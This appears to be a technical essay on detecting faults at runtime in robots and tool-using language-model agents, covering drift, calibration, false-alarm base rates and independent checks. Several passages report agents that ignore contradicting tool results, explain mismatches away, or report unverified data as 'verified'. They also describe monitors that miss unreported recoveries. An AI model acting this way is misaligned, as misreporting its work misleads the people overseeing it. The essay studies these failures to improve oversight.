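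Hong describes drift below the threshold as "absorbed as normal variation", but the threshold probably also depends on the length of the test. A frozen predictor does not adapt to the drift, so its error should keep growing. Suppose an alarm requires a total drift of 0.7. At 0.001 per step, the drift reaches that level at the end of a 700-step episode. At 0.0001 per step it would need 7,000 steps, so Hong's test would miss it, though a longer test might detect it. A longer test would not help with a learning predictor, because the predictor would adapt to the drift.

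### Is periodic drift undetectable?

In another experiment, Hong replaced the growing error with a sine wave that repeated every 100 steps. No detector responded to it in any robot. Hong concludes that periodic drift is "fundamentally invisible" to this kind of monitoring, because positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle.

The experiment does not support such a general conclusion, because the two kinds of drift differed greatly in size. At the same intensity setting, ε, the linear drift grows to 700ε by the end of the episode, while the sine wave never exceeds ε. When Hong analysed the error signal in HalfCheetah at ε = 0.01, the linear drift reached 7 and raised the signal's power to about 200 times normal. With the sine wave, the power was 0.8 times normal, but the wave's largest squared value was only 0.0001, compared with a normal squared error of 0.163.

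Squared errors do not cancel when averaged. Suppose the normal prediction error has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.1, and an unrelated sine wave with an amplitude of 1 adds to it. The average error is still zero, but the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.6 because the square of the sine wave averages 0.5. A detector that monitors squared errors could find a change of that size.

The size of an error does not explain every miss. With the most sensitive settings, the Doubt Index detected linear drift in HalfCheetah of 0.0003 per step, which adds up to only 0.21 by the end of an episode. Yet no detector responded to a sine wave with a height of 0.5. A lasting error may be easier to detect than one that returns to zero every 50 steps.

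The reported detection rate of zero is also puzzling. In Walker2d, the detectors raised alarms in 12–44% of episodes with almost no drift, and they should have done the same under weak sinusoidal drift. A rate of zero would make sense if Hong subtracted false alarms first. A fairer experiment would match the two kinds of drift by size and report false alarms separately.

### False alarms and calibration

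Hong reports that cumulative sum tests gave more than 95% false positives without drift. He considers them fundamentally unsuited to prediction errors because they assume steady noise. Poorly chosen settings could produce a similar result. Even with ideal noise, the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5 would give at least one false alarm in about 78% of 700-step runs. Raising h to 10 would reduce this to about 1%.

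Real prediction errors are harder to handle, because they rise and fall with the robot's stride and occasionally jump. An engineer could run the test on many recordings of normal episodes, choose the h that gives false alarms in 1% of them, and check it on new recordings. This would control false alarms as long as normal conditions stayed the same.

Calibrating the alarm limit cannot fix a score that does not separate faults from normal operation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The cumulative sum had an average AUC of 0.495, which is no better than chance, and AUC does not depend on the alarm limit. Mittag and colleagues had expected the cumulative sum to suit gradual drift. They tested one version in one environment, so a cumulative sum of a better residual might still work.

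The experiment by Mittag and colleagues also shows why steady noise is a poor assumption. Even in normal landings, the cumulative sum scored a late step higher than an early one about 64% of the time. A detector can therefore appear to detect faults when it is only responding to the stage of the landing. To avoid this, they compared each score after a fault began with a normal score from the same moment in a landing.

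A monitor with a long average time between false alarms will still raise one eventually. Liu and colleagues limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. They prove that the detection delay must then grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change. This minimum delay grows slowly, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand observations and a million. When a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods.

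### When a warning comes in time

A detector can separate faulty from normal steps well and still raise its alarm too late. In one LunarLander test, the effect of each movement grew gradually over 200 steps. The detector with the best AUC, 0.869, took an average of 326 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 left in the episode. Mittag and colleagues counted a missed fault as 334 steps, so this detector probably gave no warning in most episodes. They set its alarm threshold at the highest score from normal validation data. Another detector, which used summary statistics of recent readings, had a lower AUC of 0.799 but raised an alarm after 81 steps.

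A warning is early enough if

detection delay + response time < time to harm

where the time to harm is also counted from the start of the fault. Suppose the robot with the drifting compass leaves the path when its heading is wrong by 5 degrees, and needs 20 readings to stop. At 0.04 degrees per reading, it leaves the path at reading 125. The frozen predictor gives a warning at reading 25, which leaves plenty of time. At 0.4 degrees per reading, the warning comes at reading 3, but the robot leaves the path at reading 13, before it can stop. The faster drift is easier to detect but leaves too little time to respond.

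Hopper had even less time. When its velocity readings drifted by 0.05 per step, it fell after an average of 25 steps, before any detector raised an alarm, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began. At much higher drift rates, the error grew fast enough to set off an alarm before the fall. Hopper also fell in about half of the episodes with almost no drift, so the drift did not cause every fall.

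Hong recommends external monitoring for fragile robots like this one. But an external monitor would also have to detect the drift and respond within 25 steps. Delaying the fall with a steadier gait might help more than making the detector more sensitive.

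## Agents that act through text and software

A language model agent acts through software, using a neural network trained to predict text. The agent calls tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line, and reads the text they return before choosing its next action. Its observations are words, numbers and identifiers, so a check can't simply subtract a predicted value from an observed one, as it can with a wheeled robot's speed.

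Suppose an agent has to back up a database and then delete the old backup. It starts the backup job, and the tool returns a line containing a job identifier and the word "succeeded". The expected signal could come from the probability the model assigns to any text it reads, from a prediction the agent writes down before acting, or from a separate model that simulates the tool.

### Why surprising text may not matter

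If the model gives a piece of text probability p, that text has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A job identifier made of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 4 bits of surprise per digit, or 128 in total, even though the digits are meaningless. Suppose the model gives the status word "succeeded" a 90% chance, and "completed" and "failed" 5% each. The word "failed" matters most but has only 4.3 bits of surprise.

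| Result | Identifier (bits) | Status word (bits) | Total (bits) | Safe to delete the old backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New identifier, "succeeded" | 128 | 0.2 | 128.2 | Yes |
| New identifier, "completed" | 128 | 4.3 | 132.3 | Yes |
| New identifier, "failed" | 128 | 4.3 | 132.3 | No |
| Identifier already shown, "failed" | About 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | No |

A failed backup has the lowest total because the model can copy an identifier that appeared earlier. Engineers could subtract the model's expected surprise at each point. The random identifier would then add nothing to the total, but "completed" and "failed" would both still score about 3.8 bits. Because these words are equally unlikely but have opposite meanings, a useful check has to compare meaning or consequences.

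Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured text surprise in a simulated shop's customer service. They either replaced the order record returned by a tool with an error message or falsified one field, using a payment identifier that did not belong to the customer or a valid but wrong order status. They then calculated the record's average surprise twice, first given only the tool's description and then given the whole conversation. The conversation always made true records easier to predict, and it should help less when a record contradicts it.

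| Altered record | More surprising given the tool's description | Conversation helps less | Changes in the most likely next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 28, including 16 to looking up data again |
| False payment identifier | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | None |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 15, including 9 to changing stored data and none to looking it up again |

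The false payment identifier stood out in 30 of the 31 cases where the true one had appeared earlier in the conversation, and in none of the other six. The false status often contradicted the conversation only through its meaning or the shop's rules, and text surprise detected it no better than chance. Yet the false status was the change that pushed the agent toward altering the shop's data. Xu and colleagues scored the agent's likely next actions without letting it finish the tasks. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and a larger one might detect the contradiction better.

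### Predictions stated before acting

An agent that states its prediction in advance can limit it to what matters. Before starting the backup, it could write that a new file of about 2 gigabytes should appear. This check doesn't use the identifier, and an empty file fails it regardless of the status word.

Some agents already check their predictions against what they observe. The computer-using agent in *PreAct* (2026) stores a description of what the screen should look like after each step of a task it has done before. When it repeats the task, it compares that description with the live screen before each action. It continues without calling the language model if they match and returns to slower reasoning if they differ. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot-planning agent lists the expected outcome of each skill, such as two glued blocks rising together. If the blocks separate, the sequence stops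 by default, and the agent can revise its plan or its model of the glue.

The idea is older than language models. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) traces it to Cox's 2007 work on "immediate expectations", the expected effects of the last action. The designer of that planning system chooses which effects to compare.

This choice is also the method's weakness, because the check covers only what someone listed. A backup of the wrong database could pass by producing a new file of about the right size. The tool's output may not reveal the mistake either. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the system without producing informative output. A command that deletes the wrong file may print nothing, as expected, so the agent would have to list the remaining files to find the mistake.

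### Language models as simulators

A separate model can predict the tool's whole response, so nobody has to list the effects in advance. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls such a model a text world model. The model's predictions are in words that people and other programs can read, so its errors are easier to inspect than those of a world model that predicts latent states.

The largest of these experiments is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which the Qwen team at Alibaba trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web pages, search engines and phone apps. The team tested how well the models predicted 2,170 real responses, using GPT-5.2 to compare each prediction with the real response on accuracy, consistency and three other qualities. The larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100, against 58.3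 for GPT-5.4, 57.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 54.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

The scores show where prediction is hard, though they are not percentages of correct predictions. The best score was 70.1 for tool calls and 37.8 for search, where the model must predict constantly changing web content. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. This is a problem for a runtime check because a mismatch looks the same whether the wrong fact came from the prediction or the tool.

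The benchmark's matching rules are a practical way to compare meaning. Predictable content, such as the text of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Details that existed before the agent started, such as software versions, need only be plausible. Timestamps, process numbers and session tokens need only the right format and range. These rules would raise an alarm if "failed" appeared in place of "succeeded", but not if a job identifier was new. The rules must suit the task, because checking only the format would also accept the false payment identifier in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

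An alarm triggered by every difference between predicted and real output would go off far too often, mostly without a fault. In *ObsSpec* (2026), a small world model predicted terminal output to speed up agent training. Its prediction matched the real output exactly in 66.4% of 47,762 attempts and differed in 30.5%. In the remaining 3.1%, the tool finished before the prediction was ready. The match rate was 80.0% for the command that displays a file but only 48.5% for Python commands. Rather than requiring an exact match, *MemWM* (2026) judges predictions by whether they preserve the facts that affect what an agent should do next.

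Agents may not use a simulator even when it is accurate. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let agents try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In the navigation, puzzle and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models, except those in the GPT-5 family, still did worse on average with access to it. Across all the experiments, which also included questions about images, some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. The models were GPT-5 and older, and the tasks were visual, so the result may not apply to newer agents that work with text.

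### Whether agents notice unexpected results

An agent can read a contradictory result and carry on, whereas a passenger finds nausea hard to ignore. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents noticed a fault separately from what they did next. Six models worked through 24 tasks involving file systems, travel bookings, share trading and similar software. In most runs, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a plausible but false value, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with one item missing.

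The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with explicit errors, 58.8% of runs with false values, and 26.8% of runs in which the tool worked correctly. Some of the 58.8% therefore probably reflects a general tendency to report problems. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning.

A newer model showed a similar weakness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with altered inputs but had succeeded with the original ones. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. This sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model notices altered inputs overall.

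Agents also fail to use unexpected information that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would find them. In one benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the documentation described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b encountered this text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%. On terminal tasks, three models found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in 37–50%.

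More reasoning helped on the terminal tasks. When gpt-oss-120b had found the solution, it used that solution 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort. An agent might avoid a ready-made answer because using it looks like cheating, so low use does not always mean the agent overlooked the answer.

### Noticing without acting

An agent that notices a mismatch must still change its plan in a way that addresses the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from publicly released recordings, mostly of older systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued unchanged in 19. One agent responsible for verification noted that some gyms' distances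 were "simulated", then reported those gyms as verified.

Even when agents responded to a problem, they never fully removed the error. They typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. The sample exaggerates this weakness because it includes only failed runs, which leaves out those in which agents used the evidence and recovered. Claude labelled the recordings, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well its labels about evidence agree with human judgment.

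Kraishan's experiment also separates noticing a problem from acting on it. The reasoning versions of the models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The share of runs that reached the right end state did not differ significantly between the two versions. Among runs with the same kind of fault, noticing the problem was associated with better recovery, but differences between the models explained part of this association.

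Agents can also recover from an error without reporting it. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which most runs recovered from one altered tool result, often without acknowledging the earlier error. A monitor that reads only the agent's comments would miss these corrections. It would also count a run as a success if the agent commented on a problem and then ignored it.

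### When one model does everything

In many agents, the same language model predicts an action's result, reads the actual result and judges whether they match. Suppose the model predicts that a backup will write 2 gigabytes, but the backup tool reports "succeeded, 0 bytes written". The model may explain the difference by assuming that nothing has changed since the last backup. This could be true, since some backups store only changes. But the agent then treats the mismatch as resolved without any new evidence and deletes the old backup.

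Saving the prediction before the action makes it harder for the model to excuse a difference between the prediction and the observation, because it can't later revise what it expected. A fixed rule, such as a minimum file size, also leaves no room for interpretation. A model that compares meanings can handle more situations, but it can also excuse a difference more easily.

Nobody has reliably measured how often agents explain mismatches away. Kraishan tried to count such cases using a language model as a judge, but the model's labels agreed too poorly with a person's for the count to be reliable. In most of the disagreements, the person labeled the agent as acknowledging the problem, while the model labeled it as explaining the problem away.

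There is also good evidence that a model can correct itself. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi gave agents mathematics tools that sometimes returned a false result. Without a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 72% of the affected problems correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 81%. When the program made each model reconsider before submitting its final answer, both reached 100%. One agent received 88/5 for an expression, worked out that the answer should be 16, and rejected the tool's result.

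An optional check helped much less, because the agents seldom used it. They called a fresh copy of the model to review a result in only 7 of 54 affected runs. The required check may have succeeded partly because the problems were easy enough for the models to solve without tools. The false result appeared only once, so in 11 of the 55 runs with the required check, the agent got the correct value by repeating the same call.

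Kraishan found no such improvement from adding an instruction to check every tool result, although the test covered only Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning. The instruction did not force a separate checking step, and the agents had to follow it during longer tasks. The agents also could not work out a missing list item or a changed account balance the way they could redo a sum.

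To catch an error, an agent has to check information that reveals it. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that data-analysis agents received, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. On 34 numerical tasks in one agent framework, success rates fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 100% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original tables remained correct, so an agent could have found the error by inspecting them.

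On a larger set of 118 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 89% of the time after one attempt. It succeeded 90% of the time when it was given its first answer and asked to check the source data, and 100% of the time when it made a second attempt without seeing the first answer. The first answer may have biased the check, but the scoring program may also have been too strict, because human annotators rated the two methods equally on a sample of 20 tasks.

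Tao and Yin then ran 24 more tasks twice each, controlling the data available for the second look. With correct data, fresh attempts succeeded in all 48 runs, and reviews of the earlier work succeeded in 47. When the data was still false, both methods failed every time.

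## Giving the agent an independent reference

The data-analysis agents that Tao and Yin tested could recover from a false result only when they had access to correct data. The delivery robot also needs information that a fault has not affected. It could get this from several sources, each covering different faults.

| Reference | Independent of | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
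| Radar that measures ground speed | Wheel grip and the camera lens | Wheels slipping on leaves | Delivery to the wrong house |
| Physical or legal rules | The training data | A reported jump of 5 metres in a tenth of a second | A wrong speed that is still possible |
| Frozen copy of the world model | Anything learned after deployment | A slowly drifting compass | Gaps in the original training data |
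| Several world models | One network's chance errors | An unfamiliar street where their forecasts differ | A mistake they all make |
| Scores from held-out normal runs | The runs used for training | A residual too large for normal driving | A fault with a normal residual |
| Customer who confirms the delivery | The robot's sensors and forecasts | Delivery to the wrong house | A near miss on the way |

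### Different kinds of sensors

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, argue that several networks interpreting the same camera may well fail together, while sensors that use different physics plausibly fail independently. But even sensors that use different physics can degrade together, as a camera and a laser scanner can in heavy rain.

Independent sensors also don't help if the software combines their readings badly. Jha and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never determined where she was heading.

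When sensors disagree, the agent has to decide which to ignore. Voting requires several sensors that measure the same thing. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* uses a world model's surprise instead. Its simulated car receives seven inputs, including a camera, lidar and several overhead maps. The method looks for the combination of inputs that causes the least surprise and ignores the rest. Checking all 127 combinations would be slow, but a faster search did about as well. The method also removes inputs at random during training so that a missing one would not itself cause surprise.

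They then corrupted up to five inputs with noise, glare, flicker or delay. The agent usually scored at least as well as three comparison agents, one of which had trained on noisy images. Delayed images lowered every agent's score.

In these tests, at least one input always stayed clean, and the world behaved as the model predicted. On wet leaves, the same method could keep the delivery robot's wheel counters because they match the forecast, and ignore the camera, which detects the slip.

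### Rules that must hold

Some rules hold whatever the training data contained. Jha and colleagues give the example of a van with a picture of a bicycle on its rear doors. As a car approaches the van on a freeway, the car's object detector starts to report a bicycle. The car could use the rule that freeways are closed to bicycles to infer that the object is still a van. But a rule about what people should do is weaker than a law of physics, because a cyclist might be on the freeway illegally.

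The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes monitors that check whether a robot is obeying explicit rules as it works and can halt it so that a person can intervene. This is easier than proving in advance that a policy will always obey the rules, but the guarantee is weaker. Some monitors also forecast violations. If the forecast comes from a learned model, the monitor again depends on predictions that may be wrong. A correct rule about keeping half a metre from the kerb is little use if the predicted distance is wrong.

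### Frozen copies and ensembles

A frozen copy of the world model can reveal drift that a learning copy absorbs, but it also flags every harmless change as an error. A robot deployed in summer might raise alarms all autumn. Running both copies helps narrow down the cause. If the learning copy predicts well and the frozen one predicts badly, there has been a lasting change. Someone then has to find out whether the environment or a sensor changed before replacing the frozen copy. Replacing it automatically every month would gradually build any sensor fault into the reference.

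Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use a frozen network differently. They give it random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so the difference measures novelty. But both networks receive their input through the policy's own encoder, so they can't detect a change that the encoder discards.

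Networks trained on the same data can share mistakes, but an ensemble of them can still be useful. Seo and colleagues used disagreement between networks to keep a simulated robot arm out of unfamiliar situations as it pulled the middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of trials with no safeguard, 30% with a safeguard that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with theirs. The share of trials it left unfinished rose from 1% to 8%.

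Cao and Bansal tested this method on other tasks and found it too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. In a simulation, the networks' predictions disagreed so often that the arm stalled. They also fed delayed images to the world model of a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In one run they examined closely, the networks' predictions were poor but still agreed. Cao and Bansal's own method, which responds to the observed prediction error, prevented twice as many failed throws under this delay as the best alternative.

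### Setting the limit from normal runs

Held-out normal runs give engineers a reference for how large a score can be when nothing is wrong. Conformal prediction turns these scores into an alarm limit without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Each run gets one score, such as its largest residual. For N scores and a permitted false alarm rate α, the limit is the score with rank

k = (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up

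With 99 normal scores and a 5% false alarm limit, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If conditions stay the same, a new normal run's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when added to the other 99. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true rate has about a 90% chance of being between 2% and 9%.

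With N calibration runs, the lowest false alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). Ward and colleagues calibrated their cable-handling robot on seven normal runs, so they could not have guaranteed a rate below 12.5%, and they chose 15%. The "+ 1" in the formula also matters more in small samples. With ten runs and a 10% limit, the formula sets the threshold at the highest score, which gives a false alarm rate of about 9%. Using the second-highest score would double that to about 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction and so treats its false alarm level as approximate.

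The guarantee does not ensure fault detection. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any choice of score. Even a random score would satisfy it, with alarms in 5% of normal runs and 5% of faulty ones.

It also requires the deployed runs to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators work can break this assumption. Recalibrating on recent runs would restore the false alarm rate, but if those runs contain a fault, the fault will fall within the new limit.

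Cao and Bansal adjust their limit continuously and avoid this problem by using it for something other than an alarm. After each check, they update the share of past errors, a, that the limit should leave above it:

new a = a + λ(α − e)

Here α is the target share, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. With their values of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error above the limit lowers a by 0.04, which raises the limit. Any other error raises a by 0.01. These adjustments balance when one error in five exceeds the limit, even if conditions keep changing.

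An alarm based on this limit would stop sounding during a lasting fault, because the limit would rise with the errors. Cao and Bansal's controller becomes more cautious as the limit rises, because it considers every state within that distance of the forecast and acts on the most dangerous one. They cap the distance to exclude states that make no physical sense.

### How well calibrated detectors work

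The detector from Römer and colleagues raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain what to do. They tested it on five robot tasks, three simulated and two real, and compared three ways of using successful runs to set its alarm threshold.

| Limit | Failures caught | Successes passed | Average time of alarm, as share of maximum run length | False alarm guarantee |
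|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varying during the run | 72% | 84% | 47% | Yes |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 87% | 45% | Yes |
| Set separately at each moment | 91% | 65% | 30% | No |

The limit without a guarantee caught the most failures and gave the earliest warnings, but it stopped about a third of successful runs. With the same limit, an alarm that went off at either sign of trouble caught every failure but let through only 5% of successful runs.

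The two conformal limits gave false alarms in 16% and 13% of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues had set the permitted rate between 1% and 10%. The tests included objects and starting positions that were absent from the calibration runs, which may explain the difference. The researchers also calibrated on the runs they had used for training, which the guarantee does not strictly allow.

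Calibration can't fix a score that stops working in new conditions. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five novelty detectors on OpenVLA, a robot policy that follows written instructions. The detectors' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.76 on familiar tasks. On new tasks, four of the five scored close to chance, between 0.49 and 0.55. One of those four was the method from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which had caught 91% of failures in Ward and colleagues' cable test.

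Published results can also be somewhat optimistic because of how the false alarm limit is chosen. Zhang and colleagues tried several limits for their Foresight detector and reported the one with the best balanced accuracy, but an engineer deploying it would have to choose the limit in advance.

### Checking the outcome

Outcome checks can catch a wrong goal. For example, a customer can report that the parcel never arrived even if every image matched the robot's forecast. For the software agent that has to delete an old backup, a short program could restore the new backup into an empty database and count the records. The result would not depend on how the agent explained an odd status message.

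A person provides an independent check only if they have independent information. A supervisor watching through the robot's muddy camera is likely to make the same mistake as the robot. Timing also matters, because the customer's report comes after the robot has left, while the restored backup can reveal a problem before the agent deletes anything.

Jha and colleagues suggest using a simulator to find blind spots before deployment. Suppose a car's vision system cannot detect red cars. Its model of the road will contain no red cars either, so its predictions will match its observations and the prediction error will stay small until a collision. A simulator has the true position of every car, so a program can compare those positions with the vision system's detections. This works only for objects and conditions that the simulator's designers thought to include.

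### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and a detector catches 95% of faults but also raises false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. A million episodes contain 100 faults and 999,900 normal episodes. The detector raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because they contain so many failures. In Huang and colleagues' surgical experiment, four out of five runs failed, so about 306 of their monitor's 308 alarms were real. If only one episode in 10,000 had a fault, about one in 260 of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

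A lower false alarm rate would help, but calibrating for it takes a lot of data. For half the alarms in the first example to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Conformal prediction would need at least about 10,500 normal episodes to guarantee that rate.

A second, independent check is more practical. If it also catches 95% of faults and gives 1% false alarms, both checks will raise alarms for about 90 of the 100 faults and 100 of the normal episodes. Almost half of these alarms are real, although missed faults rise from 5 to about 10. Most of the false alarms will remain if the checks aren't independent, for example if they use the same encoder and the same shadow confuses both.

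The second check also makes it more practical to have people handle alarms. If each alarm takes a person five minutes, handling every alarm from the first detector would take about 840 hours per million episodes. Handling only those where both checks agree would take about 16 hours.

### From a large error to a likely cause

A passenger can't tell from nausea alone whether the ship's motion or something they ate caused it. An agent can keep the individual residuals and use them to narrow down the cause.

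Jha and colleagues propose a two-level design for this. The lower level uses a model of the surroundings to predict what each sensor should detect, such as where the lane markings will appear in the next image. Small prediction errors adjust the model slightly, much as in Oman's observer. When an error is large, the upper level diagnoses it, reasoning more slowly and drawing on general knowledge such as traffic rules.

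The diagnosis depends on the pattern of errors. If one sensor briefly gives a large error, the upper level ignores it for a while and relies on the others. If low sun keeps dazzling the cameras, the car might change lanes to drive in a truck's shade. If many sensors give large errors at once, the model of the road is probably wrong and must be revised or rebuilt. To prevent surprises, the upper level can also add possible hazards to the model, such as an unseen vehicle behind a truck, so that the car leaves room for them.

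The paper describes a conceptual design and includes no experiments. Its rule for a single disagreeing sensor would have failed on the Airbus A321 with two frozen vanes, because the one sensor that disagreed was correct.

### Choosing a response

Because most alarms may be false, the first response should be minor and easy to reverse. The delivery robot could start by slowing down, which would also help identify the cause. At 0.2 metres per second its wheels may grip again, and the residual would disappear. If the camera still measures only 60% of the commanded speed, a dirty lens becomes more likely, and a ground radar reading could then confirm it.

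If the problem continues, the robot could switch to a simple controller that engineers have verified separately, such as one that pulls over and stops. Jha and colleagues recommend conventional software for this kind of override because engineers can check it by established methods. But a simple controller can also make things worse if it doesn't account for the main system's plan. For example, a car might move out to give a cyclist more room, and its lane-keeping software might then steer it back toward the cyclist.

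A fallback also needs reliable information about the surroundings. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* tested a simulated car in an unfamiliar situation that called for a cautious response, such as pulling over. Without that response, the car failed every time. When the researchers forced the response, the car still failed 63% of the time because the unfamiliar images had disrupted its internal state. Rejecting the images and relying on the world model's predictions reduced failures to 8%. This can work only for a short time, since the predictions gradually drift from the real surroundings.

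The agent can also ask for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it. The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of a level, and compared ways of deciding when to do so.

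An ensemble-based detector did no better than choosing levels at random. Two simple methods worked best, though only moderately well. In one, the agent asked for help when its policy gave even its preferred action a low probability. In the other, the agent had a small, fixed chance of asking at every step, so it asked more often in levels that took longer. The second method worked because running past the coin did no harm in the game. A robot that spends a long time on the wrong task may already have caused damage by the time it asks for help.

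Help can take time to arrive, so Plaut suggests that agents act cautiously until it does, or stop if nobody is available. In a test with 12 language models and 144 simulated software tasks, researchers added an instruction to quit whenever the model could not rule out negative consequences. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment did not include an equally detailed safety instruction without the option to quit, so part of the gain may have come from telling the models to be careful.
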